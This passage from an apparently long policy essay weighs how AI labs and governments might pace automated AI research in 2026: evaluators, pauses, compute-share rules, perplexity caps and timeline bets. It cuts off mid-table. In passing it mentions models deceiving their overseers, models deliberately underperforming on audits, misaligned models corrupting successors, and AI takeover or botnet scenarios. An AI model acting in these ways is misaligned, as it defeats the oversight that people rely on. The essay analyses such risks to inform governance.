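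Most of the metrics measure automation that has already happened, so a warning may come late. They could also miss the most important change. If AI did nearly everything except choose the direction of research, automating that last task would barely change the metrics but might greatly speed up progress.

Reports also need to be frequent, because an annual report could have missed the whole five-month rise in Anthropic's automation index. Outsiders need to check the reports, since a lab might understate automation to avoid regulation or exaggerate it to impress investors.

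### Evaluators with a desk and a badge

One way to check is to put outsiders inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give permanent outside evaluators desks in its offices, badges, company computers and permissions similar to those of its internal risk teams. According to Infobae, this was the only one of Amodei's three proposed steps that Anthropic took on without waiting for others. Altman replied the same day, in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), that it was "a great idea" and that OpenAI would do the same.

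Embedded evaluators can notice things that a company's reports leave out. They can ask engineers whether people really read the code they approve, or whether managers grant exceptions to the permission list. Regulators already use similar arrangements in other industries. Chan and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has resident inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks.

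Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes the comparison with banks. He argues that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas METR, which would monitor Anthropic, has no such power behind it. He also doubts that a company can restrain itself when its safety concerns conflict with its financial interests, and notes that Amodei's worries have not led him to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

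Karpf is right that evaluators without legal powers can't stop a lab. They can still influence it through publicity, so their freedom to publish is important. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment show the limits of that freedom. An employee couldn't publish trade secrets either, so giving evaluators employee-like access does not by itself solve this problem. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence behind it.

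A better arrangement would let evaluators show the redacted evidence to a government body in confidence and publish their conclusions without the lab's approval. It would also protect them from losing access after an unwelcome report, because evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill have a reason to soften their criticism.

Legislation could provide some of this. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles for AI laws in Amodei's follow-up essay, which include embedded evaluators with employee-like access and compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing. But a law may take years, while METR was assessing research at Anthropic within weeks of the promise. Voluntary access may be most of what outsiders get if automated research arrives in 2028, whereas arrival in 2045 would leave time to give evaluators the powers of bank supervisors.

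### Does knowing about rivals calm a race?

Better information clearly helps the people who have to prepare for automated research, but its effect on rivals is less certain. Suppose a lab with a six-month lead wrongly believes that a competitor has a secret model as good as its own. The lab skips three months of safety work that it could have done while easily staying ahead. An accurate report on the competitor would have prevented this. But if the secret model did exist, an accurate report would give the lab a stronger reason to hurry.

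The race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which open knowledge of capabilities can be an information hazard, allows a rough test. The test assumes that two labs each regard the other's success as no better than a disaster, and that each at first knows only its own capability, which is closer to reality than knowing neither. With µ at 1, the leader then sets its safety level at half its capability. Once both labs know both capabilities, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead. The table applies these rules to a leader with a capability of 0.8.

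| Rival's capability | Chance of disaster if each lab knows only its own capability | Chance of disaster if both capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 90% |

Sharing knowledge about progress makes the race safer if the rival is less than half as capable as the leader, and more dangerous if the rival is closer than that. The two effects cancel out over all possible pairs of labs, and the average chance of disaster is 67% with or without sharing.

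Sharing gives better results when the labs are less hostile. If enmity is 0.5 instead of 1, sharing helps whenever the rival is less than two-thirds as capable, and it cuts the average risk from 56% to 42%. Sharing might also reduce enmity, which the model treats as fixed. If sharing built enough trust to cut enmity from 1 to 0.5, the average risk would fall from 67% to 42%. The greater trust alone would lower it to 56%, and the shared information would lower it the rest of the way.

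Applying the model to today's labs suggests that publishing a detailed ranking would be risky. The leading American companies are within a few months of one another, so more exact information would probably confirm that the race is close. Sharing such information could do more good between the United States and China, where the gap is larger and fear of a hidden project could do more damage. However, the labs already know a lot about each other from released models, so the effect of a report would depend on how much it added about unreleased ones.

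Labs can also reveal how far the field has come without revealing who is ahead, through industry totals or averages, provided enough of them take part. If only two labs report and their average automation share is 30%, the lab with 26% can work out that its rival has 34%. If five labs report and the average is the same, it learns only that the other four average 31%. Governments could collect the individual figures and publish the average.

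Sharing totals wouldn't remove the danger between countries. Chan and colleagues warn that a modest lead in military research could become decisive during an intelligence explosion, which might tempt a rival to strike first. A public sign that the explosion had begun could prompt that attack. Keeping everything secret is also risky, because a government that relies on spies and rumours may wrongly conclude that an explosion is happening. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries share incidents and agree on norms for reporting early warning signs. Such an agreement would work best if the countries also settled in advance what each would do after a warning, so that they would talk before anyone attacked.

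Telling labs where they rank is most dangerous near the end of the race, when a lab that learns it is behind may be able to catch up in time only by skipping safety work.

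## How have labs slowed down, and what further limits are proposed?

A lab that learns it is behind has less reason to skip safety work if its rivals are slowing down too. The leading American labs have no agreement to slow down together. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some of their work and then asked for rules that would bind everyone. Most of their delays applied to particular models, and OpenAI's figures suggest that such delays do little to slow a lab's overall research.

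### From a dropped promise to delayed training

Under its earlier safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026 no longer requires a pause when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A pause would have hurt the company most in that situation.

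Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June. In April, *Dario's weird race to the top* (Bau, 2026) praised the company's restraint and predicted that Wall Street and the national security establishment would want the pause to end quickly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wrote in October that the pause had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

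*Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing in June that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development. At that time, Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They were asking for the means to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown.

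Between July and September, OpenAI paused some of its training after incidents with its own agents. It explained part of this decision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September.

### Why time may be worth more now

Amodei called for a slower pace because of the Hugging Face break-in and AI's growing role in building its successors. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

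He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outsiders confirm they have done so. Training and technical progress would continue.

Amodei judges a delay by what researchers could do with the extra time. He argues that they could have done little with a delay in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Today's models can deceive their overseers well enough for researchers to provoke the behaviour, look for its causes and test remedies. Anthropic's experiments with automated safety researchers also needed agents capable enough to do the research.

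This argument is convincing for alignment research but less so for other preparation. Strong security, new laws and verification technology take years regardless of what the models can do, so an earlier start would have helped. But labs and governments could have started on them without a pause. Their delay is a reason to criticise how they used the years since 2023, but only a weak reason to think they should have paused then.

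On its own, Amodei's argument could justify putting off a slowdown forever, because researchers will learn even more from next year's models. But the danger is also growing, so a lab has to slow down after its models become worth studying and before they can do irreversible harm. Amodei thinks that time has come. Someone who expects automated research in 2045 could accept his reasoning and still conclude that it is too early to slow down.

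### Anthropic's limits of November 2026

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make future models more capable. It can use the model for alignment, security and other safety work immediately. The Straits Times reports that Amodei may lengthen the wait over time. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

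Anthropic also delayed pretraining (the initial large-scale stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller research continued. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security work by then. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. Staff reassigned to security and monitoring found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Anthropic has also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones until it gets better at detecting misuse.

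Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. People would have time to study a new model before it helped to build the next one. How much this slows research depends on how much better the new model is, because the lab can keep using the old one in the meantime. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of W days delays progress by

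delay = W × (1 − 1/s).

| Waiting period | New model makes research 1.1 times as fast | 1.5 times | 2 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1 day | 5 days | 7 days | 13 days |
| 60 days | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days | 54 days |
| 90 days | 8 days | 30 days | 45 days | 81 days |

A 14-day wait barely slows a lab when each model improves only modestly on the last. It has more effect when each model greatly speeds up the work, which is also when people most need the time, but even then the effect is small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, optimistically assumes six more generations of Claude once full recursive self-improvement takes off. Over those generations, Anthropic's 14-day rule would add at most 12 weeks, and the wait that Amodei wants in law would add at most 12 to 18 months.

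A law would also have to settle details that a voluntary experiment can leave vague, such as when the 14 or 90 days begin, since labs train a model in several stages. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the legal wait would apply to models much more capable than earlier ones, so a lab might avoid it by making many small upgrades. Under Amodei's proposed law, public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or deployment, which is a stronger power than requiring a wait.

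The delay to pretraining probably slows Anthropic more than the 14-day wait. At twice the company's earlier pace, six weeks of work produce as much progress as three months did before. But the delay loses less than that, because researchers kept working on smaller models and can apply what they learn to the January training run.

### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Altman and Brockman therefore want to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Before passing each capability threshold,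 a developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model.

To define the thresholds, OpenAI suggests perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had guessed among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

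Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs, Diario TI reports. One reason is that labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability of 1 in 2^300. If the first model divides the passage into 100 tokens, its perplexity is 8. If the second divides it into 150 tokens, its perplexity is 4, although it predicts the passage no better. Auditors could correct for this by scoring predictions per character instead of per token, on text that no lab has used for training.

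A second problem, which is harder to fix, is that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a lab could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much better at research. The other tests would have to detect these improvements, and OpenAI hasn't said which tests it would use. It has promised to publish its own perplexity over time, but outsiders cannot verify the figures because they come from the company's internal code.

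The proposal is also much less specific than Amodei's. It does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. It gives no perplexity score for human intelligence as a baseline for measuring how far a model has exceeded it. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman himself described it as a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

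Amodei and OpenAI disagree mainly about who should set the limits. Amodei wants them set by law, whereas OpenAI wants shared standards and gives governments no specific role. The two proposals could still work together. Amodei welcomed the perplexity measure as a step towards a common yardstick, and a law could use such a yardstick to define which models have to wait.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to pause

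OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. An agreement among labs could solve both problems. Alaga and Schuett (2023) worked out how one might operate in *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Their scheme has five steps:

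1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and the developers put precautions in place.
5. Each developer resumes work only after it meets agreed safety thresholds.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 resembled the second step, but nothing obliged its rivals to take the third.

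The scheme has four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, all hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any model fails, or be required by law to test and pause.

The two versions based on agreements could violate antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Companies that jointly hold back a product can look like a cartel, even if they do it for safety, and customers might pay more or wait longer. A shared auditor reduces the contact between rivals, but they have still promised to pause together. Purely voluntary pauses carry less legal risk, though a lab can't rely on its rivals to join in. A legal requirement avoids the antitrust problem because the government makes the decision.

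This is why Amodei thinks labs need government support. The second step of his September plan asks companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". OpenAI's proposal for shared standards could face the same difficulty if the standards delay products. Before passing a full safety law, a government could help by explicitly permitting narrow agreements, such as a joint pause after a dangerous incident.

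### Where the computing power goes

Even a pause that every lab joins may have little effect if it covers only the most dangerous models. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, for example, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but a 17.2% rise for other classes offset about 85% of that fall, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

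These percentages reveal roughly how much computing power was involved. If Astra-class models had a share a of the total before the restriction, then

0.172 × (1 − a) = 0.85 × 0.592 × a,

which gives a share of about 25%. Astra's fall therefore equalled about 15% of the total, and the rise elsewhere put back almost 13 percentage points. Total use fell by only about 2%.

The restriction did very little to reduce the amount of research, but it may still have served its purpose of keeping a model with dangerous hacking abilities in a safer place. The figures cover one week and don't measure how useful the replacement work was. If lessons from smaller models carry over to the largest ones, OpenAI lost very little progress, but if few do, progress towards the next frontier model may have slowed by much more than 2%.

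Anthropic's limits allow the same kind of substitution. During the 14 days, its researchers can use the previous model, and during the pretraining delay they can improve the methods for the postponed run. A limit on one model is therefore best suited to containing that model's dangers. To slow automated research as a whole, a government would need to limit research across the company, or at least restrict how the company uses the freed computing power.

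### Rules for a whole company

The AI Futures Project has designed several such rules for the United States. It suggests starting with the simplest and moving to better but harder ones, using either minimum shares or older models but not both.

| Rule | What a company must do | How outsiders would check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all its computing power to serve outside customers | Confirm that no computers are training new models | Staff can still make existing models more efficient, and the company may store up data for later training |
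| Minimum shares | Use, for example, 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Inspect computing records and confirm that the safety work is public | Safety research can also improve capabilities |
| Older models only | Use a model for AI R&D only if its training ended at least nine months earlier | Examine what models do and decide which work counts as AI R&D | The boundary can be unclear |
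| Maximum risk | Keep the estimated risk of catastrophe below a set level | Have several independent teams estimate the risk from inside the company | The estimates depend on judgement, and companies or politicians may try to influence them |

The second rule deals directly with substitution by setting minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. If customers get 70% and safety research gets 25%, only 5% remains for making models more capable. A company could try to get around this by having an outside firm use the company's models to generate training data and send it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on data from customers.

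Companies could also label capabilities research as safety research. Regulators would struggle to tell the two apart, so companies would have to publish the code and results from their safety computing, with exceptions for details such as a model's design. A company that did capabilities research there would pay the full cost and share the benefits with every rival. But if the rules required too much openness, researchers might avoid using the company's best methods in safety experiments for fear of revealing them. The AI Futures Project would start with a share of about 5% and raise it to 25% once the rules seemed to work.

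Percentages alone don't set a fixed limit, because if a company triples its computing power, 5% of the new total is three times as much as before. The plan therefore has auditors test the company's internal models and lets the government tighten the percentages if capabilities rise too fast. In case a company trains its models to do badly on these tests, auditors could give the models extra training on research tasks to bring out hidden abilities and search the company's work for signs of deliberate underperformance.

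The nine-month rule is a version of Amodei's waiting period, but about three times as long as the longest wait he wants in law. The longer wait makes the public more likely to have access to a model before the company uses it for research. It would also delay the point at which a misaligned model could corrupt a successor. Like the shorter wait, this rule would slow research most if progress would otherwise be very fast, so people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming have less reason to oppose it.

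A maximum-risk rule would be the best of the four if governments could run it well. It rewards companies for choosing safer but less efficient methods and lets them move faster when they can show that doing so is safe. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which full-speed development carries a 75% risk of irreversible AI takeover and the rule cuts this to about 40%. With three companies, the limit in this example is roughly 1% risk per company per month.

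That limit is extremely high, as the AI Futures Project admits. By comparison, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The monthly limit has to fall if the dangerous period gets longer. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, their combined risk reaches 40% after 17 months and 60% after 30 months. To keep the combined risk at 40% over 30 months, each company's monthly limit would have to be about 0.6%. Slowing down therefore makes people safer only if it reduces the monthly risk by more than it lengthens the period.

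The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors, backed by government penalties, should be enough to enforce rules within one country. Employee interviews and whistleblower protections would help, and cryptographic proofs could later confirm what software a computer had run without revealing the company's secrets.

### Google, Washington and Beijing

Whether Google slows down will test whether voluntary slowdowns can spread. Freedom Bunker reports that Google has released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series since mid-October, the latest on 18 November. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If only Anthropic makes delays of that size, Google could soon be ahead.

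The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. In September, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amodei writes that the accord recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. But Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

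That position may not last. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports growing calls for restrictions. States have done most of the regulating so far, and Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that they can exceed in most areas.

China and the United States agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. The United States calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). A reporting channel could keep an accident from becoming a military crisis, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

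The AI Futures Project argues that American limits would be worthwhile even if China set none. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models and methods to copy or steal. American companies could use that year to improve their security. They might gain a larger lead in the most powerful systems, since China may steal the results of a lab that races ahead with weak security.

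On this estimate, the United States could gain about a year without an agreement with China, but would need an agreement to gain more. Amodei wants an "extra year or two". *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's larger plan, aims to gain years or even decades, and puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation.

An international agreement is much harder to verify, because governments can hide data centres, tamper with equipment and interfere with supply chains. Inspectors might attach devices to a data centre's network to check what its computers are doing. Countries could also modify their data centres to run finished models but not train new ones. If an emergency came before this technology was ready, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips.

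A long agreement could also create a compute overhang, which could lead to a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. *AI 2040* therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", so that neither side could abandon the agreement and keep its stockpile of chips. *AI 2040* also proposes making all AI research public, which would make cheating easier to detect and remove much of the incentive for secret work. However, the AI Futures Project thinks doing this alone would be less attractive for the United States.

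### Who benefits from a slowdown?

Companies that ask for limits may expect to profit from them. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* points out that Anthropic would keep earning billions of dollars from its existing models while its competitors paused. Tech Trenches is suspicious of the timing of Amodei's second essay, which appeared 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. It kept selling new products, including two models released on 9 November.

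Nobody outside the company can confirm when pretraining would otherwise have started. But a false statement to investors carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. The share price rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though an index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy shares. The evidence that Anthropic chose the delay to impress investors is weak, and the evidence that the delay was expensive is equally weak.

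The details of a rule matter more than its proposers' motives. A requirement to use 70% of computing power to serve customers would suit OpenAI and Anthropic, which have many customers. A new company with few customers would have to find more quickly or leave chips idle, even if its research was safer. Regulators could exempt small developers, but would then need to stop large ones from moving their research into small subsidiaries.

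Limits also give power to whoever enforces them. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the leading labs to write the rules in their own favour.

The AI Futures Project shares part of this concern. A government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, and the company would struggle to prove bias. Fixed shares of computing power apply to every frontier company equally, so favouritism is easier to expose. Amodei's fixed wait of 90 days leaves officials little discretion, but the power to extend it could let them hold back one company for much longer than its rivals. A law could reduce this danger by requiring officials to publish their reasons for each extension and allowing a quick appeal to a court.

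### Slowing down or stopping

Häggström considers all of this far too weak. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's first essay, he described the plan as slowing to 50 km/h when the only safe choice was to stop. After the second essay, he thought 85 km/h would have been more accurate.

The comparison assumes that the driver can't learn where the edge is. Amodei expects researchers to find it by studying today's models, and if they can, slowing down gives them time to avoid it. Even on his view, Anthropic's 14-day wait is hard to defend because it is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants everyone to accept. The Straits Times describes the difference as a sign of investor pressure to keep up with rivals.

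When strict limits should begin depends on the arrival date. The AI Futures Project is confident that they should apply from about the arrival of the automated coder, which it defines here as the point when companies would rather fire all their software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median dates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. Partly because these dates differ, they disagree about whether to start now. Some think strict limits would clearly help today, while others expect them to have little effect or to help slightly.

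Starting limits early delays the automated coder more than it lengthens the dangerous period afterwards, when extra time is probably most valuable. It could also reduce the American lead before the lead is needed. But a government that waits for the automated coder may act too late, because more dangerous systems could exist by the time everyone agrees that the coder has arrived. The members all support a moderate trial now, and they think a requirement to use 5% to 20% of computing power for safety research would do the most immediate good. Companies and auditors could then work out what to publish and how to check it before stricter limits are needed.

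## How should a lab choose when the date is uncertain?

The members of the AI Futures Project share a plan but disagree about when to start it, partly because they expect the automated coder in different years. Forecasters within a single lab may also disagree, giving dates from 2028 to the 2040s, but the lab still has to decide now how many people to put on safety, when to use its lead and what evidence should make it stop. It can start by estimating how much a delay would help if automated research came early, and how much if it came late.

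### What a delay is worth

The following example uses invented numbers, for illustration only. Suppose automated research would cause a disaster with a probability of 40% if it arrived today, and every 24 months of preparation halve that risk:

chance of disaster = 40% × 2^(−t/24)

Here, t is the number of months of preparation before automated research arrives. The lab is three months ahead of its only serious rival, whose system would be twice as risky as the lab's.

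| What happens | Months of preparation | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival in 18 months, no delay | 18 | 23.8% |
| The lab alone delays by three months, within its lead | 21 | 21.8% |
| The lab and its rival both delay by 12 months | 30 | 16.8% |
| The lab waits longer than three months, and its rival arrives first | 21 | 43.6% |
| Arrival in 72 months, no delay | 72 | 5.0% |
| Arrival in 72 months, and both delay by 12 months | 84 | 3.5% |

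A joint delay of one year cuts the risk by 29% whether automated research is 18 or 72 months away. But the risk is much larger if arrival is early, so the delay removes 7 percentage points in that case and only 1.5 if arrival is late. If the lab gives early arrival a 30% chance and late arrival 70%, its overall risk is 10.6%, and two-thirds of that comes from early arrival. The lab should therefore prepare mainly for early arrival, even though it thinks late arrival is more likely.

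Delaying alone is a much worse bet. A three-month delay, which would use up the lab's whole lead, lowers the risk by 2 percentage points if the lab has judged its lead correctly, but raises it by about 20 if the lead turns out to be slightly shorter. The lab should therefore be about 91% sure of its lead before delaying that long, and labs rarely know their leads that well. A two-month delay would achieve two-thirds of the 2-point reduction, bringing the risk down to 22.4%, and leave a month's margin for error.

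The 43.6% depends on the assumption that the rival is twice as risky. If the rival were equally careful, its system would arrive after 21 months of preparation with a risk of 21.8%, and the lab's long wait would have made the world slightly safer. But if the rival is more than 9% riskier, losing the lead is worse than not waiting at all. If every lab believes its competitors are riskier than it is, at least one of them is wrong.

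These results also depend on how quickly preparation lowers the risk. If halving the risk took six years instead of two, a joint delay of one year would save 3.7 points with early arrival and 2.2 with late arrival. The case for concentrating on the early date would then be much weaker.

### When to use the delay

Suppose instead that only the last 12 months before arrival are useful for preparation, because earlier systems are too different from the dangerous ones. This is an extreme version of Amodei's view that extra time is worth more once models are good enough to study. The risk is then 28.3% whether automated research arrives in 18 months or 72.

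A joint 12-month delay at the end, when researchers already have the nearly automated systems, doubles the useful time from 12 to 24 months and cuts the risk from 28.3% to 20%. The same delay at the beginning also postpones arrival by a year, but it adds no useful months, so the risk stays at 28.3%. If every month of preparation counts equally, the timing of the delay makes no difference.

Preparation combines slow work, such as security, with alignment research that needs models not yet built. A lab should therefore start the slow work early and save most of its delay for the last 12 months before automated AI research arrives. To do that, it has to recognise when those months begin, which is hard if it doesn't know the arrival date.

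The model leaves out a lot. It measures preparation only in months, although a lab could also double its safety staff. It assumes delay has no downside, so it omits the people AI might have cured, the computing power that builds up during a pause and the chance that a rival cheats. It also ends when automated research arrives. If progress then became ten times faster, much of the risk would depend on what the lab did in the following weeks, and being able to stop at that point might matter more than an extra year of preparation.

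### Weighing early against late scenarios

To compare scenarios, a lab can multiply the probability of each by how much its own work would reduce the risk in it. That reduction depends on what others will do anyway. Suppose governments and other researchers would lower the risk in the late-arrival scenario to 1% without the lab's help. The joint delay would then reduce that risk by only 0.3 percentage points, because so little would be left to remove.

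People often use this reasoning to argue for concentrating on early arrival, because few others will have prepared for it and AI systems would be more likely to seize control. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts both points but argues that they don't settle the question. "Leverage" here means the good an effort would do if a given scenario came true. The note doesn't consider how likely each scenario is.

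Forethought compares three scenarios, in which AI R&D is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If automation comes later, people concerned about AI risk have more time to raise money, hire staff and improve their understanding. Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is good, so Forethought multiplies the reduction in takeover risk by the expected value of a future without a takeover.

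The note gives two separate estimates of that value, one from each author. Each estimate is the product of four probabilities: that a world without a takeover would also avoid extreme concentration of power, avoid other catastrophes, put people with good enough values in charge, and avoid serious failures of moral reflection or compromise.

| Full automation by the end of | One author's estimate | The other author's estimate |
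|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both authors put the highest value on 2035. They expect early automation to bring rapid progress, which would make it easier for a small group to seize power. Late automation gives China more time to take the lead, and they think extreme concentration of power is much more likely there. (The first author's 2045 probabilities actually multiply to 0.16, so the gap between 2035 and 2045 is a little smaller than the note gives.)

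On these estimates, lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well have that much more effect in the 2027 scenario. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be 2.1 to 6 times larger after eight years. Forethought tentatively suggests that people working on problems other than takeover, such as AI-assisted coups, should focus on dates like 2045, since their work matters only if no takeover happens first.

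The opposing case is stronger for a lab than for a philanthropist, because a lab can change how it trains and guards its own systems within weeks. Today's leading labs are also much more likely to build the first automated researcher if it arrives by 2028 than if it arrives in 2035 or 2045.

Forethought's value estimates are also a weak reason to shift attention away from early dates. Forethought writes that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked the 2027 scenario first. Much of the result depends on guesses about Chinese rule and about whose values are good enough.

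As a hypothetical example, suppose a lab's safety team could lower the risk by two percentage points if automation came in 2027 and by one point if it came in 2035. If the lab considers only the risk, it should concentrate on 2027 as long as it thinks that date is at least half as likely as 2035. If it also values the 2035 future 40% more than the 2027 one, it should concentrate on 2027 only if that date is at least 70% as likely. The difference in value therefore changes the decision only for labs that think 2027 is between 50% and 70% as likely as 2035.

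Less than a year after the note appeared, METR's evidence of acceleration has made the 2027 scenario more plausible. But anyone preparing for it now has only 13 months left, which favours work that can produce results quickly. A lab can still divide its efforts, with its own staff working mainly on early arrival and its outside grants going mainly to work on late arrival.

### Acting on a date or on a trigger

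A lab can decide to have a safeguard ready by a certain date, or it can set a trigger and introduce the safeguard when its systems reach a specified capability or its research reaches a specified speed.

Anthropic uses both dates and triggers. In February 2026 it set itself a target of 1 January 2027 for developing an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October, nearly three months early. Anthropic's safety policy lists similar work among its plans for the point when AI automates research, so in this case the date came before the trigger.

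Fixed dates suit work that takes a long time, and it is easy to check whether a lab has met them, but a lab that relies on a wrong forecast will act too early or too late. Triggers, which tie action to a measured result, don't depend on a forecast, but someone has to measure the right thing and admit what the measurement shows. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data leave society exposed.

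### Which thresholds the labs have set

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated AI research. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", in which AI capabilities advance at twice the normal pace, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

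The normal pace here means both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve this. Anthropic clarified the definition in April because the February version, which used AI progress from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, could mean either doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity.

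OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and requires safeguards during development too if the capability is "Critical". In the 2025 version, the self-improvement capability is High when a model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. It is Critical when AI does research at a superhuman level, or when the company produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

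The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two thresholds for AI research. The table compares the policies with a proposal by Tom Davidson of Forethought.

| Policy | What crosses the threshold | What the developer should then do |
|---|---|---|
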